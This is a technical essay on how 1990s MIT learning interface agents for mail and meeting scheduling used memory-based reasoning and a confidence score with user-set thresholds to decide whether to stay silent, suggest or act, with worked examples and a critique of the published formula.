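# Confidence thresholds in learning interface agents: when to act, suggest or stay silent

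## Agents that learned by watching, and the choice they faced

A learning interface agent is a program that learns to help with an application, such as a mail reader or a calendar, by observing how the user operates it. Pattie Maes, who directed the Autonomous Agents group at the MIT Media Lab, built several such agents with her students between 1992 and 1995. The agents predicted what the user would do with each new message or meeting invitation. They gave each prediction a confidence score, and the user set two thresholds that determined whether the agent stayed silent, made a suggestion or acted without asking.

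Most software of the period worked by direct manipulation, in which nothing happened until the user clicked, typed or chose from a menu. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) argued that this would serve the growing number of untrained users badly. They wanted to add what the computer scientist Alan Kay had called indirect management, in which the user and the program both start exchanges, watch for events and carry out tasks. Nicholas Negroponte had proposed delegating work to an agent in the interface in 1970, and by 1991 Apple, Hewlett Packard and Digital had all produced videos of the lifelike assistants they expected to sell one day. But nobody had worked out how such a program would learn enough about a particular person to be useful.

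The group took its answer from the way a human assistant learns a job. A new assistant knows little about the employer's habits and may not be much help at first. After some weeks of watching and asking, the assistant can take over a few tasks, and later more. Kozierok and Maes (1993), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, made the same comparison with a personal secretary and concluded that the user should hand over work gradually, and could decline to hand over any until the agent's predictions were good enough. They were answering Ben Shneiderman, a leading advocate of direct manipulation, who had argued that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was sophisticated and autonomous from the start. Starting with an agent that can do very little at least gives the user time to learn how it behaves.

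### The meeting agent and the mail agent

The first was the meeting agent, which Kozierok and Maes presented in Orlando in January 1993. Each person in an organisation was to have a separate copy, attached to a calendar program, and the copies exchanged invitations as structured e-mail. A user who received an invitation could accept it, decline it, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. The agent stored each response together with the situation in which the user gave it. In this literature, a situation is the list of feature values that describes a moment of decision. Here it held thirty-two details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. The agent used the stored cases to predict the user's response to the next invitation.

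The agent could also find a time for a meeting. The organiser's agent asked the other agents when their users were free, listed the slots that suited everyone, and asked each agent to rate them. To rate a slot, an agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation for that time, just as it did for real invitations. It then scored the slot by how favourable the predicted response was and how strong the prediction was. The organiser's agent added up the ratings, giving more weight to people whom the other participants considered important.

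The mail agent went through more versions. The "mail clerk" that Maes and Kozierok described in 1993 ran inside a mail program that the group had written from scratch so that an agent could hook into it. For each message, the agent recorded the sender, the recipients, the subject keywords, whether the user had read or answered it, and what the user then did with it. It learned to sort messages into the user's own mailboxes and to mark some for a reply or a follow-up. If a user almost always saved messages from one mailing list in one folder, the agent could offer to save them there.

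Max Metral, another member of the group, moved the agent into a mail program that people already used. Owens (1993), in *a presentation of interest*, forwarded the announcement of Metral's talk that July on his thesis, "Design of a Generic Learning Interface Agent". Metral was then modifying Eudora, a Macintosh mail program, so that it could exchange commands with an agent meant to serve several applications. According to the announcement, the agent would begin by suggesting actions and "later could take actions for you independently". A year later, Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, reported that several people were using the Eudora agent on their actual mail. To get around the agent's slow start, they had also made it possible for an agent with too few cases of its own to ask other users' agents what their users would do.

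By 1995 the mail agent was called Maxims. MIT News (1995) reported in *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* that it worked with Eudora on Macintoshes and PCs, prioritized messages by sender, and picked out which ones to archive, forward or delete. Once it had observed enough of the user's habits, it displayed a recommended action in an extra column. The user could easily ignore this suggestion.

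### Why the group wanted learning

In *Intelligent Software* (1995), Maes used the example of a mail message to contrast learning with the two existing ways of building an agent. The message contains the word "meeting", and the user, an executive, wants it copied to an administrative assistant.

One way is for the executive to write a rule that forwards every message containing that word. Commercial mail packages already allowed this, as did research systems such as Oval. Maes and Kozierok objected to the effort involved. The user has to notice that a rule would help, write it in an abstract language, and keep it up to date as working habits change.

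Alternatively, an engineer can give a program the knowledge it needs to work out the right response. Maes imagined a mail agent of this type containing the facts that people may have assistants, that this user's assistant is called George, that an assistant should know the boss's schedule, and that a message with "meeting" in it may bear on that schedule. From these the agent deduces that George should get a copy of such a message. Maes and Kozierok cited UCEgo, a program that advised people on using UNIX, as a real example. Building such a knowledge base takes a great deal of work, and little of it can be reused for the next application. The knowledge is also fixed once the engineer has finished, so the program cannot adapt to one user's peculiarities or changes of habit. Maes also worried that people may find it hard to trust an agent that someone else has instructed.

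A learning agent needs neither the rule nor the facts about George. It records that this user keeps forwarding such messages to the same person, and after enough repetitions it can offer to forward the next one. The technique, memory-based reasoning, predicts the user's action from the most similar remembered situations. It still requires some engineering, since the group chose by hand which features of a message or a meeting the agent would record. A habit that depends on something outside that list, such as a conversation in the corridor, would appear random to the agent, however regular it was.

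The National Science Foundation helped pay for the research. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the project aimed to find the necessary and sufficient conditions for an interface agent to obtain the information it needs to "program itself". Maes and Kozierok named two conditions for learning to work. Use of the application has to involve a lot of repetitive behaviour, because otherwise the agent has nothing to learn. That behaviour also has to differ between users, because if everyone does the same thing, an engineer may as well program it once for all of them.

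An agent can learn from a user only if the user's actions repeat. Whether learning is worth the effort compared with engineering an agent depends on how much users differ, which in practice is a matter of degree. Lashkari, Metral and Maes used the mail of two graduate students, under the names Calvin and Hobbes, in a demonstration. Both students moved messages from a music mailing list called "bpm" into a folder for later reading. After reading messages addressed to them personally, Hobbes deleted his, while Calvin filed his in various folders. Calvin's agent could borrow the shared habit from Hobbes's agent, but it had to learn the filing from Calvin.

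These agents needed a confidence score because they learned from examples. A rule written by the user either applies or does not, and the user can tell in advance which messages it will catch. A learned prediction, however, is a guess from past cases. Some guesses are based on dozens of near-identical messages and others on a couple of loosely similar ones, so the agent needs a way to treat them differently.

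### Three options for one message

Suppose that a new message arrives for Calvin, addressed to the bpm list. In most of the similar situations in the agent's memory Calvin moved the message to his bpm folder, so the agent predicts that he will do so again. It has three options:

- It can stay silent and leave the message where it is.
- It can suggest the folder and wait for Calvin to accept or do something else.
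- It can move the message itself and leave a record for Calvin to inspect later.

Which of these is best depends on what Calvin would do with the message, which the agent doesn't know. If it is an ordinary post about music, moving it straight away saves him the most effort. But people sometimes send subscription requests to the list, and Calvin deletes those. If the agent has seen few such requests, or if nothing in the features it records sets them apart, it will predict that he will file them in the folder too.

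One kind of error is to do too much. When the agent files a subscription request, it has acted wrongly, and Calvin must notice the mistake before he can correct it. When it only suggests the wrong folder, it distracts him, which is less harmful, but the harm grows with every bad suggestion. Middleton (2002) similarly warns in *Interface agents*, a review of the field, that interface agents that are too eager and keep interrupting with irrelevant information annoy their users and add to the overall workload.

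The other kind of error is doing too little. An agent that stays silent about an ordinary post leaves useful work undone, and if it always stays silent, Calvin gains nothing from installing it. Even a suggestion can be too little. If Calvin has accepted the same folder forty times in a row, asking him again takes effort the agent could have spared him. These omissions are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

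Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The animated paperclip in Microsoft Office is the best-known example from the period. According to *Son of paperclip*, a 2001 press article, the original algorithm used Bayesian probability to decide when the paperclip should appear. It seemed too cautious, so the final product used a cruder algorithm that made the paperclip pop up more often. The researcher Eric Horvitz later wondered whether he should have fought harder for the original. The change made the feature more prominent, as intended, but prominence is a poor measure of how much the feature helped users.

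A better predictor would reduce both kinds of error. If the predictor stays the same, the agent can only choose which predictions to act on, which to suggest and which to withhold, based on their confidence scores.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of the predictions made at 0.8, about 80% turn out right. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated score satisfies

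P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that the score takes. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves mean. One can measure it by pairing every right prediction with every wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten predictions about Calvin's mail, giving the six right ones a confidence of 0.3 and the four wrong ones 0.1. Discrimination is perfect because the right prediction has the higher confidence in all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Calibration is terrible because predictions at 0.3 should be right 30% of the time but are always right, while those at 0.1 are never right.

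A threshold of 0.2 is ideal for this score, because the agent files six messages, all correctly, and leaves the other four alone. But Calvin would have to know to set it at 0.2. If he reads the score as a probability and asks the agent to act only above 0.8, the agent will never do anything. If the two values were 0.95 and 0.85 instead, the ranking would be the same and discrimination would still be perfect, but with a threshold of 0.8 the agent would act on all ten predictions, including the four wrong ones.

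A second agent makes the same ten predictions and gives each a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated on these messages. But it is useless for choosing between the predictions, because they are all tied and any threshold lets through either all ten or none.

Discrimination lets a threshold separate good predictions from bad ones, and calibration lets the user set that threshold without a trial run. A user whose agent has only discrimination can still find a workable setting by looking through a record of past predictions, provided that a given confidence score keeps the same meaning as the agent collects more cases.

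The MIT papers made claims about both calibration and discrimination without separating them. Kozierok and Maes wrote that their agent had "an estimate of the quality or accuracy of its suggestion", which is a claim about calibration if one takes "accuracy" literally. Maes and Kozierok reported that, in tests on simulated users, the meeting agents came to assign high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of the incorrect ones. That is a finding about discrimination, and a score could have this property even if its numbers were as far off as 0.3 and 0.1 in the example. Yet the user had to pick two thresholds and let the agent file mail and answer invitations based on them. What properties must a confidence score have for a threshold on it to be a sensible way to delegate?

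## How the agent chose an action from remembered cases

The agent made each prediction by memory-based reasoning, then gave it a confidence score. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz published the method in 1986 in *Toward memory-based reasoning*. They thought that machine reasoning should rest on recalling specific past episodes. Most learning programs of the time instead extracted general rules from a set of examples and then worked from the rules alone.

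In the MIT agents the procedure had five steps:

1. Store each situation together with the action the user took in it.
2. When a new situation arises, compute its distance from every stored situation.
3. Keep the N closest. The meeting agent used N = 5.
4. Compute an action score for each action that occurs among those N.
5. Predict the action with the highest score.

The agent added a new case after every action by the user, whether or not it had predicted that action. Kozierok and Maes treated an accepted suggestion exactly like a decision the user had made alone. This is reasonable if users think about suggestions before accepting them, but if a user accepts them out of habit, the agent records its own guesses as the user's decisions.

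### The distance between two values

The second step is harder because most of the features are not numbers. The difference between two meeting lengths is easy to calculate, but it is less clear how to measure the distance between two senders.

Stanfill and Waltz treated two values as close if they had tended to occur with the same outcomes. Wilson and Martinez (1997), in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, illustrate this with a program that decides whether an object is an apple. Red is closer to green than to blue, because red and green are both common colours for apples. For a mail agent, the outcomes are the user's actions, so two senders are close if the user does the same things with their messages.

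Payne, Edwards and Green (1997), in *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, set out the formulas when they adapted the method for a mail agent of their own, called Magi. Let P(c | i) be the share of stored cases with value i in which the user took action c. The distance between values i and j of the same feature is then

d(i, j) = Σ (P(c | i) − P(c | j))²

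where the sum runs over all the actions c. It is 0 if the user has treated the two values identically. It reaches its maximum of 2 if each value has always led to a single action and the two actions differ.

Suppose Calvin has received ten messages each from Ann, Bob and a shop. He filed nine of Ann's in a project folder and deleted one, filed eight of Bob's in the same folder and deleted two, and deleted all ten from the shop. The distance between Ann and Bob is (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.02, while the distance between Ann and the shop is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. The agent has no information about who these senders are, but it will treat a message from Bob as good evidence about what Calvin will do with one from Ann.

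### The weight of a feature

Some features say much more than others about what the user will do, so the agent multiplies each distance by a weight. Stanfill and Waltz's weight for a feature that has value i in the new situation is

w(i) = √(Σ P(c | i)²)

again summed over the actions. If a value has always led to the same action, its weight is 1. The more evenly the user's actions have been spread, the lower the weight. Ann's is √(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.91. A sender whose messages Calvin files half the time and deletes half the time gets √0.5, about 0.71.

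The agent weights each value of a feature separately, which suits mail well. If the user always saves messages from a certain mailing list in one folder, the sender is enough to predict the action and should count heavily. If a message comes from a colleague who writes about everything, the sender is a poor predictor, and the agent should give more weight to the subject line. A single fixed weight for "sender" would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

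The total distance between the new situation x and a stored situation s is the weighted sum over all features f:

D(x, s) = Σ w(x_f) × d(x_f, s_f)

The weights come only from the new situation, so unlike an ordinary distance, the distance from Ann's message to the colleague's can differ from the distance in the other direction.

The weight formula ignores the number of cases behind each proportion, which is a problem when data are scarce. A value that has occurred only once has led to one action 100% of the time, so it gets the full weight of 1. A sender who has written once therefore counts as a perfect predictor, ahead of Ann with nine out of ten. Values that have never occurred are a separate problem, since their proportions are 0/0. Wilson and Martinez set these proportions to 0 in their tests. In the weight formula, that would give an unknown sender a weight of 0, and the agent would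 have to rely on the other features.

The MIT group may have changed the weight formula. Maes and Kozierok referred readers to Stanfill and Waltz for the details, but the sample weights they printed for the meeting agent range from 0.65 down to 0.05. With k possible actions, the formula cannot give a weight below 1/√k, so a weight of 0.05 would require at least 400 actions, and a person answering a meeting invitation has only a handful. Either the group rescaled the weights or the numbers were meant as an illustration.

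### The action score

Once the agent has the N closest situations, it groups them by the action the user took. The action score is the sum of the inverse distances in each group:

score(A) = Σ 1/D(x, s)

where the sum covers those of the N neighbours in which the user did A. This works like a vote in which closer cases count for more. If the neighbours are all about equally far away, the action with the most neighbours wins. If one neighbour is much closer than the others, it can outvote them: a single case at distance 0.1 contributes 10, while four cases at distance 1 contribute 4 between them.

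An exact match has a distance of 0, so 1/distance is undefined. Kozierok and Maes gave no rule for this, although it must come up in practice. Two posts to the same list by the same person, for example, may well agree on every feature the agent records. An implementation would have to treat such a match separately, most naturally by choosing the action from the matching case.

The prediction also depends on the choice of N. With N = 1, a single odd decision by the user can determine it. A large N reduces the effect of such decisions but makes the agent less likely to predict actions that the user takes rarely. Payne and colleagues saw this when they tested Magi on 408 messages sorted into twelve mailboxes. Their nearest-neighbour method used ten neighbours, so a mailbox with only three messages could supply at most three of the ten votes. The method was almost always right about two mailing-list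 digests with 27 and 90 messages but did badly on a smaller digest, which they attributed to the number of neighbours.

Kozierok and Maes had argued that memory-based reasoning might predict better than methods that extract rules, because it keeps every detail of the individual cases. But in the Magi tests, a rule-learning program called CN2 was right 65% of the time on average, against 57% for the nearest-neighbour method, so keeping every detail doesn't guarantee better predictions. The tests used one user-sorted collection and a modified version of the memory-based method, so they don't show that the MIT group chose wrongly.

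The group also kept the cases because they made predictions easy to explain. The agent could justify a prediction by showing the user the earlier meetings or messages it was based on, and the user needed no special language to understand them.

### A message that fits two folders

Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), used a numerical example to show where the MIT design struggles, as part of their case for an agent that asks the user more questions. A user files messages from David Fleming in a folder called David, and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in a folder called Hockey. Then David Fleming sends a message with the subject "Hockey pool".

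Fleming and Cohen gave the sender a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the Cc field 0.08 and the date 0.01. Four stored messages are closest to the new one. The Cc field is empty in all five messages, so that feature adds nothing.

| Stored message | Sender distance | Subject distance | Date distance | Total distance | User's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.8714 | File under David |
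| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8892 | File under David |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.9086 | File under Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9090 | File under Hockey |

For the first message the total is 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.8714. The action scores are

David: 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 = 2.272

Hockey: 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 = 2.201

The agent predicts that the user will file the message under David, by a margin of about 3%.

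The agent's distances reflect only what the user did with earlier messages, not the meaning of the words. The Habs are a hockey team, so a person would connect the "Habs" message with a hockey pool, but the agent places "Habs" almost as far from "Hockey pool" as it places "Hi".

The margin depends on small details. David outscores Hockey only because the sender's weight is 0.90 and the subject's is 0.88. Yet Fleming and Cohen also write that the user filed David Fleming's messages under David in 95% of past cases, and "Hockey pool" messages under Hockey in 100%. Putting those percentages into Stanfill and Waltz's formula gives the sender a weight of about 0.95 and the subject a weight of 1. With everything else unchanged, the scores become roughly 2.00 for David and 2.09 for Hockey, so the agent would predict Hockey instead. A fifth neighbour filed under Hockey would also have changed the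 prediction. The original gap between the scores is only 0.07, which such a message would have closed from any distance below about 14, and all four neighbours are less than 1 away.

The action score ranks actions within one situation, but a score of 2.272 is not enough to determine whether the agent should act. Five neighbours that all agree, each at a distance of 2, give a score of 2.5, which is hardly higher, even though there is no competing action. Two neighbours at a distance of 0.01 give 200. The agent therefore needed a separate confidence score to compare with the user's thresholds.

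### Features and numbers

Some of the meeting agent's thirty-two hand-picked features, such as the importance of the person who called the meeting, depended on a table of ratings for people and topic keywords. The ratings started neutral. When the agent made a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning and asked whether it had given too much or too little importance to a person or a topic.

The size of the correction depended on how far the user's action was from the predicted one. Kozierok and Maes ranked the possible responses from most to least positive: moving another meeting out of the way, accepting, asking for another time, and declining. If the agent predicted that the user would decline, but the user accepted because of who had called the meeting, that person's rating went up. The user could also edit the ratings directly.

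The distance formula adds up the features one at a time, so it cannot represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. For example, several of the thirty-two features described conflicting meetings and mattered only when there was at least one conflict. Kozierok and Maes thought that a later version could generate combined features automatically, or that users could define their own by writing some LISP code, though they saw that most users would want an easier way.

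Numbers caused a different problem because the method compares values by counting past cases, and a quantity such as the hours already booked this week may rarely take exactly the same value twice. The group therefore divided each quantity into a few ranges by hand and treated each range as a single value. That gives the agent enough cases to count, but Wilson and Martinez point out that numbers at opposite ends of a range count as equal. If a range ran from ten to twenty hours, a week with eleven hours of meetings would be treated the same as a week with nineteen, but differently from a week with nine.

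### Learning overnight and forgetting

Every new case changes the proportions from which the agent computes its distances and weights. Updating them all takes time proportional to the square of the number of stored cases, so doubling the cases quadruples the time. Making a prediction is faster, because the time grows only in proportion to the number of cases. The group proposed that the agent run the updates at night.

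Their two papers from 1993 give different accounts of what this meant for the user. Kozierok and Maes wrote that the agent could not learn from anything the user did until the next day. Maes and Kozierok wrote that new cases entered the memory at once and could influence predictions the same day, while only the weights had to wait. The second arrangement is clearly better for a user halfway through a pile of similar messages. It helps less with a new sender, because the agent has no statistics on what that sender's name predicts until it has done its nightly computation.

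To limit computation and keep up with changing habits, the agent stored only up to a fixed number of cases and deleted the oldest when its memory was full. But an old case may still be useful. A busy mailing list can fill the memory in a few weeks and push out the only example of what the user does with a quarterly report, even though that habit hasn't changed. Kozierok and Maes planned to test a gradual decay in place of the sharp cut-off. They also wanted users to be able to tell the agent that part of their recent behaviour would soon be a poor guide. At a university, for example, timetables change often but a person's general preferences tend to last.

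### Made-up examples as rules

Maes and Kozierok let users teach the agent how to handle a certain kind of message without waiting for it to detect a pattern. The user could create a hypothetical message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder. The agent stored this as another case, with wildcards for all the features left blank.

This gave users something like a rule without a rule language, but it causes a problem in the distance calculation. If a wildcard adds nothing to the distance, the made-up message is at distance 0 from every real message by that sender, as the user intended. But it is also too close to messages from other people, since only the sender can distinguish it from them. It could then strongly influence the action chosen for mail it was never meant to cover. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that they had not decided how to treat such examples, either in choosing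 an action or in compiling the statistics. Kozierok was working on ways to let an example serve as a default or as a strict rule.

Fleming and Cohen objected that a rule stored this way saves no work, because the agent still has to search its whole memory before applying the rule. They preferred a separate list of rules that the agent would check first and the user could also read.

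## How the confidence score was computed and what it measured

Kozierok and Maes published the formula for the meeting agent's confidence score, and Maes and Kozierok repeated it for the general design behind both the meeting agent and the mail clerk:

confidence = [1 − (d_pred / n_pred) / (d_other / n_other)] × n_total / N

The agent replaces a negative result with 0. The quantities are:

- N, the number of neighbours the agent considers, which was 5 in the meeting agent.
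- d_pred, the distance to the closest remembered situation in which the user took the predicted action.
- d_other, the distance to the closest situation anywhere in memory in which the user did something else.
- n_pred, the number of neighbours that have the predicted action and lie within a cut-off distance. The meeting agent's cut-off was 12.0.
- n_other, the number of neighbours within the cut-off that have any other action, but never less than 1.
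- n_total, the number of neighbours within the cut-off, whatever their action.

The part in square brackets, called the "margin" here, measures how clearly the predicted action beats the alternatives. The fraction n_total/N, called the "support", is the share of neighbours that are close enough to count.

The margin is close to the action score in disguise. Suppose that all the neighbours with the predicted action are at the same distance d. Their action score is then n_pred/d, the inverse of the first ratio in the formula. If the opposing neighbours are also all at one distance, the margin is exactly

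1 − (combined score of all other actions) / (score of the predicted action)

The confidence score is 0 when the two sides are equally strong and approaches 1 as the opposition becomes negligible. The formula gives every case on a side the distance of that side's closest case. This saves some arithmetic but exaggerates the strength of a side with one near case and several distant ones.

The support limits the confidence when the agent has seen few similar situations. If only two neighbours are within the cut-off, the confidence cannot exceed 0.4, even if they agree completely.

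Multiplying the two numbers hides the reason for a low confidence score, so a threshold on the product treats different situations alike. A score of about 0.4 can mean that five nearby cases disagree, or that two cases agree and nothing else in memory is similar. In the first situation the agent could usefully ask the user which case to follow, but in the second it mostly needs more experience.

### A narrow win and a clear one

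The message from David Fleming about the hockey pool shows how the formula handles a near-tie. Fleming and Cohen printed no confidence value for it, but their distances are enough to work one out. Two of the closest messages went to the David folder, the nearer one at 0.8714, and two went to the Hockey folder, the nearer one at 0.9086. With N = 5 and no fifth message within the cut-off:

margin = 1 − (0.8714/2) / (0.9086/2) = 1 − 0.4357/0.4543 = 0.041

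support = 4/5 = 0.8

confidence = 0.041 × 0.8 = 0.03

This agrees with Fleming and Cohen's remark that Maxims would have very low confidence here and would probably do nothing.

With so few neighbours, one more message can raise the agent's confidence from almost none to a moderate amount. If the agent finds a fifth message at a similar distance that the user filed under David, the confidence rises to 0.36. If the user filed it under Hockey, the agent predicts Hockey instead, with a confidence of 0.30.

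Now suppose that four of the five neighbours agree, the nearest at distance 1, and the fifth disagrees at distance 4. All are within the cut-off, so the support is 1:

confidence = [1 − (1/4) / (4/1)] × 5/5 = 0.94

If all the distances double, the nearest agreeing case is at 2 and the dissenting case is at 8. The ratio is unchanged, so the confidence is still 0.94. Because the margin depends only on relative distance, it does not show whether the agent has seen similar messages before. A message that closely resembles four old ones and a message that vaguely resembles them can get the same margin if the opposing cases are proportionally further away.

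Only the cut-off takes account of absolute distance, and it does so in steps. Let the four agreeing cases be at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, with the dissenter still at 4:

| All distances multiplied by | Neighbours within 12.0 | Margin | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

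A neighbour at 11.9 counts in full, and one at 12.1 adds nothing to the support.

The right cut-off depends on the application. The meeting agent compared thirty-two features, so if each could add as much as 2 to a distance, the total could reach 64, and a cut-off of 12.0 could exclude a good many cases. In Fleming and Cohen's mail example, the four weights add up to only 1.87, so with every feature distance at its maximum of 2, the total would be 3.74. A cut-off of 12.0 would never exclude anything, and the support would depend only on whether the memory held five messages. A mail agent with features like these would need a much lower cut-off. Maes and Kozierok described the design for both applications but specified the cut-off only as "a given maximum".

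### A memory with one kind of action

When every remembered situation has the same action, d_other doesn't exist, so Kozierok and Maes set the margin to 1. They expected the support to lower the confidence, because this usually happens only when an agent has had very little experience.

That works for the first four cases, where confidence is at most 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. From the fifth case onwards, it can be 1. A mail user can delete five messages in the first minute, and the agent's confidence that the sixth should also be deleted may then be 1.

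The cut-off does not protect the agent here if it uses Stanfill and Waltz's distance. Every value in this memory has led to deletion 100% of the time, so the formula puts all the senders and subjects seen so far at distance 0 from each other, as if they were identical. This happens because the agent has not yet had a chance to learn which differences between messages matter.

Requiring a minimum number of cases, or of different actions, before the agent could report any confidence would have solved this problem. Without that minimum, the user has to set the do-it threshold too high for the agent to reach during the first few days.

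### Errors in the printed definitions

The definitions above differ in places from the printed ones. Both 1993 papers have the same errors, probably because one text was based on the other.

Kozierok and Maes defined n_other as the "minimum" of 1 and the number of opposing neighbours. Taken literally, this makes n_other 0 when no neighbour disagrees, so the formula divides by zero. It also makes n_other 1 whenever any neighbour disagrees, so four dissenters would count the same as one. The hockey message would then get a confidence of 0.31, which is hard to reconcile with "very low". They presumably meant that n_other has a minimum of 1, which makes it the maximum of the two numbers.

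The rule that replaces negative results with 0 supports this correction. If n_other never exceeded 1, a negative result would require d_pred/n_pred to be greater than d_other. The predicted action's score is at most n_pred/d_pred, so it would be less than 1/d_other. But the closest opposing case alone contributes 1/d_other to the score of its own action, so the agent would have predicted that action instead. The result could therefore never be negative, apart from odd cases in which some neighbours lie beyond the cut-off, and there would be no reason for the rule.

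With the corrected n_other, negative results do occur. Suppose one neighbour at distance 1 says "file", and four neighbours at distance 2 each have a different action. Filing has a score of 1 and each of the others 0.5, so the agent predicts filing. But the formula pools the four:

margin = 1 − (1/1) / (2/4) = −1

The confidence is therefore 0. Kozierok and Maes wrote that negative results usually come from several different actions among the neighbours, as they do here. But they also stated that the result is negative when d_pred/n_pred is less than d_other/n_other. This inequality is reversed. As printed, it holds for every prediction with a positive margin.

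Fleming and Cohen's own agent would treat filing as the clear choice in the same case, even though the MIT formula gives it no confidence. Their agent treats a choice as clear if its score beats the next best by a set amount, for which they suggested 10%, and filing scores twice as high as each alternative. The MIT formula is more cautious because it pools the alternatives. This suits a decision about whether to act without asking, since the agent will be wrong if the user wants any of the other four actions.

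Kozierok and Maes also gave two conflicting definitions of n_total, as n_pred + n_other and as the number of neighbours within the cut-off. These differ when all five neighbours have the predicted action, because n_other is still 1, which makes the sum 6 and the support 6/5. If the nearest agreeing case were at distance 1 and the nearest opposing case in memory at 4, the confidence would be 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 using the sum, but 0.95 counting only actual neighbours.

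There is also no rule for n_pred = 0, which happens when every case with the predicted action is beyond the cut-off. The sensible confidence score is then 0, because the agent has no nearby evidence for its prediction.

These problems are easy to fix, and a working program must have handled some of them. They matter to anyone reimplementing the agent from the papers, since a literal version would produce confidence scores that are far too high in near-ties. For the confidence calculation, Fleming and Cohen cited Kozierok's master's thesis, *A learning approach to knowledge acquisition for intelligent interface agents* (1993), rather than either paper.

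### Did Maxims use the same formula?

Maxims, the later mail agent, probably computed confidence with this formula or something close to it, though the group's papers don't settle whether the method was exactly the same. Maes and Kozierok presented the formula as part of a design they had already used for a mail agent. *Collaborative Interface Agents* describes the reasoning engine behind the Eudora agent as independent of the application and easy to adapt to calendars, and cites Kozierok and Maes for its performance. But it gives no confidence formula, so the details may have changed.

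The values they reported don't help decide the question. In the test on Calvin's mail, the agent needed about 40 examples before its confidence was consistently above 0.1. Under the 1993 formula, any message whose neighbours mostly agree would easily exceed that value. Calvin's messages may often have had conflicting neighbours, which is plausible for someone who files personal mail in many folders, or the 1994 version may have used a different scale.

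An agent used a different rule when it asked other users' agents for help. Each of those agents returned a predicted action and a confidence. The asking agent multiplied each confidence by its trust in the agent that sent it, added up the products for each action, and chose the action with the highest total. As its own confidence, it used the highest confidence that any of the agents had reported for that action.

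Trust therefore affected the choice of action but not the confidence attached to it. Suppose one agent with a trust value of 0.9 suggests filing a message with confidence 0.5, and another with a trust value of 0.1 suggests the same with confidence 0.95. If no other action has a higher total, Calvin's agent will report the 0.95 from the agent it trusts less. The group regarded this rule as provisional and was looking at decision-theoretic and Bayesian alternatives.

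### Why 0.94 doesn't mean 94%

The formula uses only distances and counts, not how often the agent's past predictions were right, so a confidence of 0.94 is not a probability, although it looks like one. Two users could produce the same arrangement of neighbours, with four agreeing and one opposed at four times the distance, and the agent would report 0.94 for both. If one user is very consistent and the other often changes her mind, the prediction will be right more often for the consistent user.

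The hockey message shows, without any test data, that the confidence score is not a probability. The agent predicts David with a confidence of 0.03, but with only two folders to choose from, the more likely one must have a probability of at least 0.5. As a margin, 0.03 is reasonable and means that the two folders are almost tied. A user who took it for a probability would conclude that the message almost certainly belongs in Hockey.

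A confidence of 0 is just as easy to misread, because the predicted action may still be the best guess and may often be right. This could be true of filing in the earlier example, where one neighbour supported it and four others each supported a different action. Replacing negative results with 0 also removes the ranking among such cases, so no threshold can separate the better guesses from the worse ones.

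Mistakes affect later confidence indirectly. If the agent predicts that the user will file a message and the user deletes it, the agent stores the deletion as a case, which lowers its confidence about similar messages. But it would have stored the same case if it had made no prediction, so it is learning how the user behaves rather than how reliable its scores are.

The obvious alternative is the share of neighbours that have the predicted action. If the user took that action in four of the five most similar cases, the share is 0.8, which is at least a frequency. It isn't necessarily calibrated either, because five cases are a tiny sample and may not be very similar to the new one. With five neighbours, it also can't take any value between 0.8 and 1. But with a large memory and more neighbours, it would come closer to the probability that the user takes the action in situations like this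 one, whereas the MIT confidence can't be interpreted this way however many cases the agent collects.

The two measures can disagree strongly, as some invented arrangements show. All the neighbours are within the cut-off.

| Neighbours | Share that agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three agree and two disagree, all at the same distance | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Four agree at 3.8, one disagrees at 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
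| Four agree and one disagrees, all at the same distance | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Four agree, the nearest at 1, one disagrees at 4 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| One agrees at 0.01, four disagree at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The share is 0.8 in three of the rows, while the confidence ranges from 0.05 to 0.94. The best argument for the MIT formula is that a dissenting case should lower confidence more when it closely resembles the new message, and the share does not account for this. Using relative distance could well improve discrimination. Some modern methods of selective prediction compare distances in a similar way.

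In the last row, one almost identical case outweighs four that are also quite close. This helps if the new message is this month's copy of a regular bill, because last month's copy is an excellent guide. But if the user put the earlier message in the wrong folder by accident, the agent becomes very confident in a mistake. The formula is especially sensitive to such accidents because it uses only the closest case on each side. Suppose all five neighbours are at distance 1 and agree, and the nearest opposing case is at distance 4, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If the user then accidentally deletes a message at distance 0.5, that case displaces one of the five and the confidence drops to 0.5, while the share of neighbours that agree drops only from 1 to 0.8.

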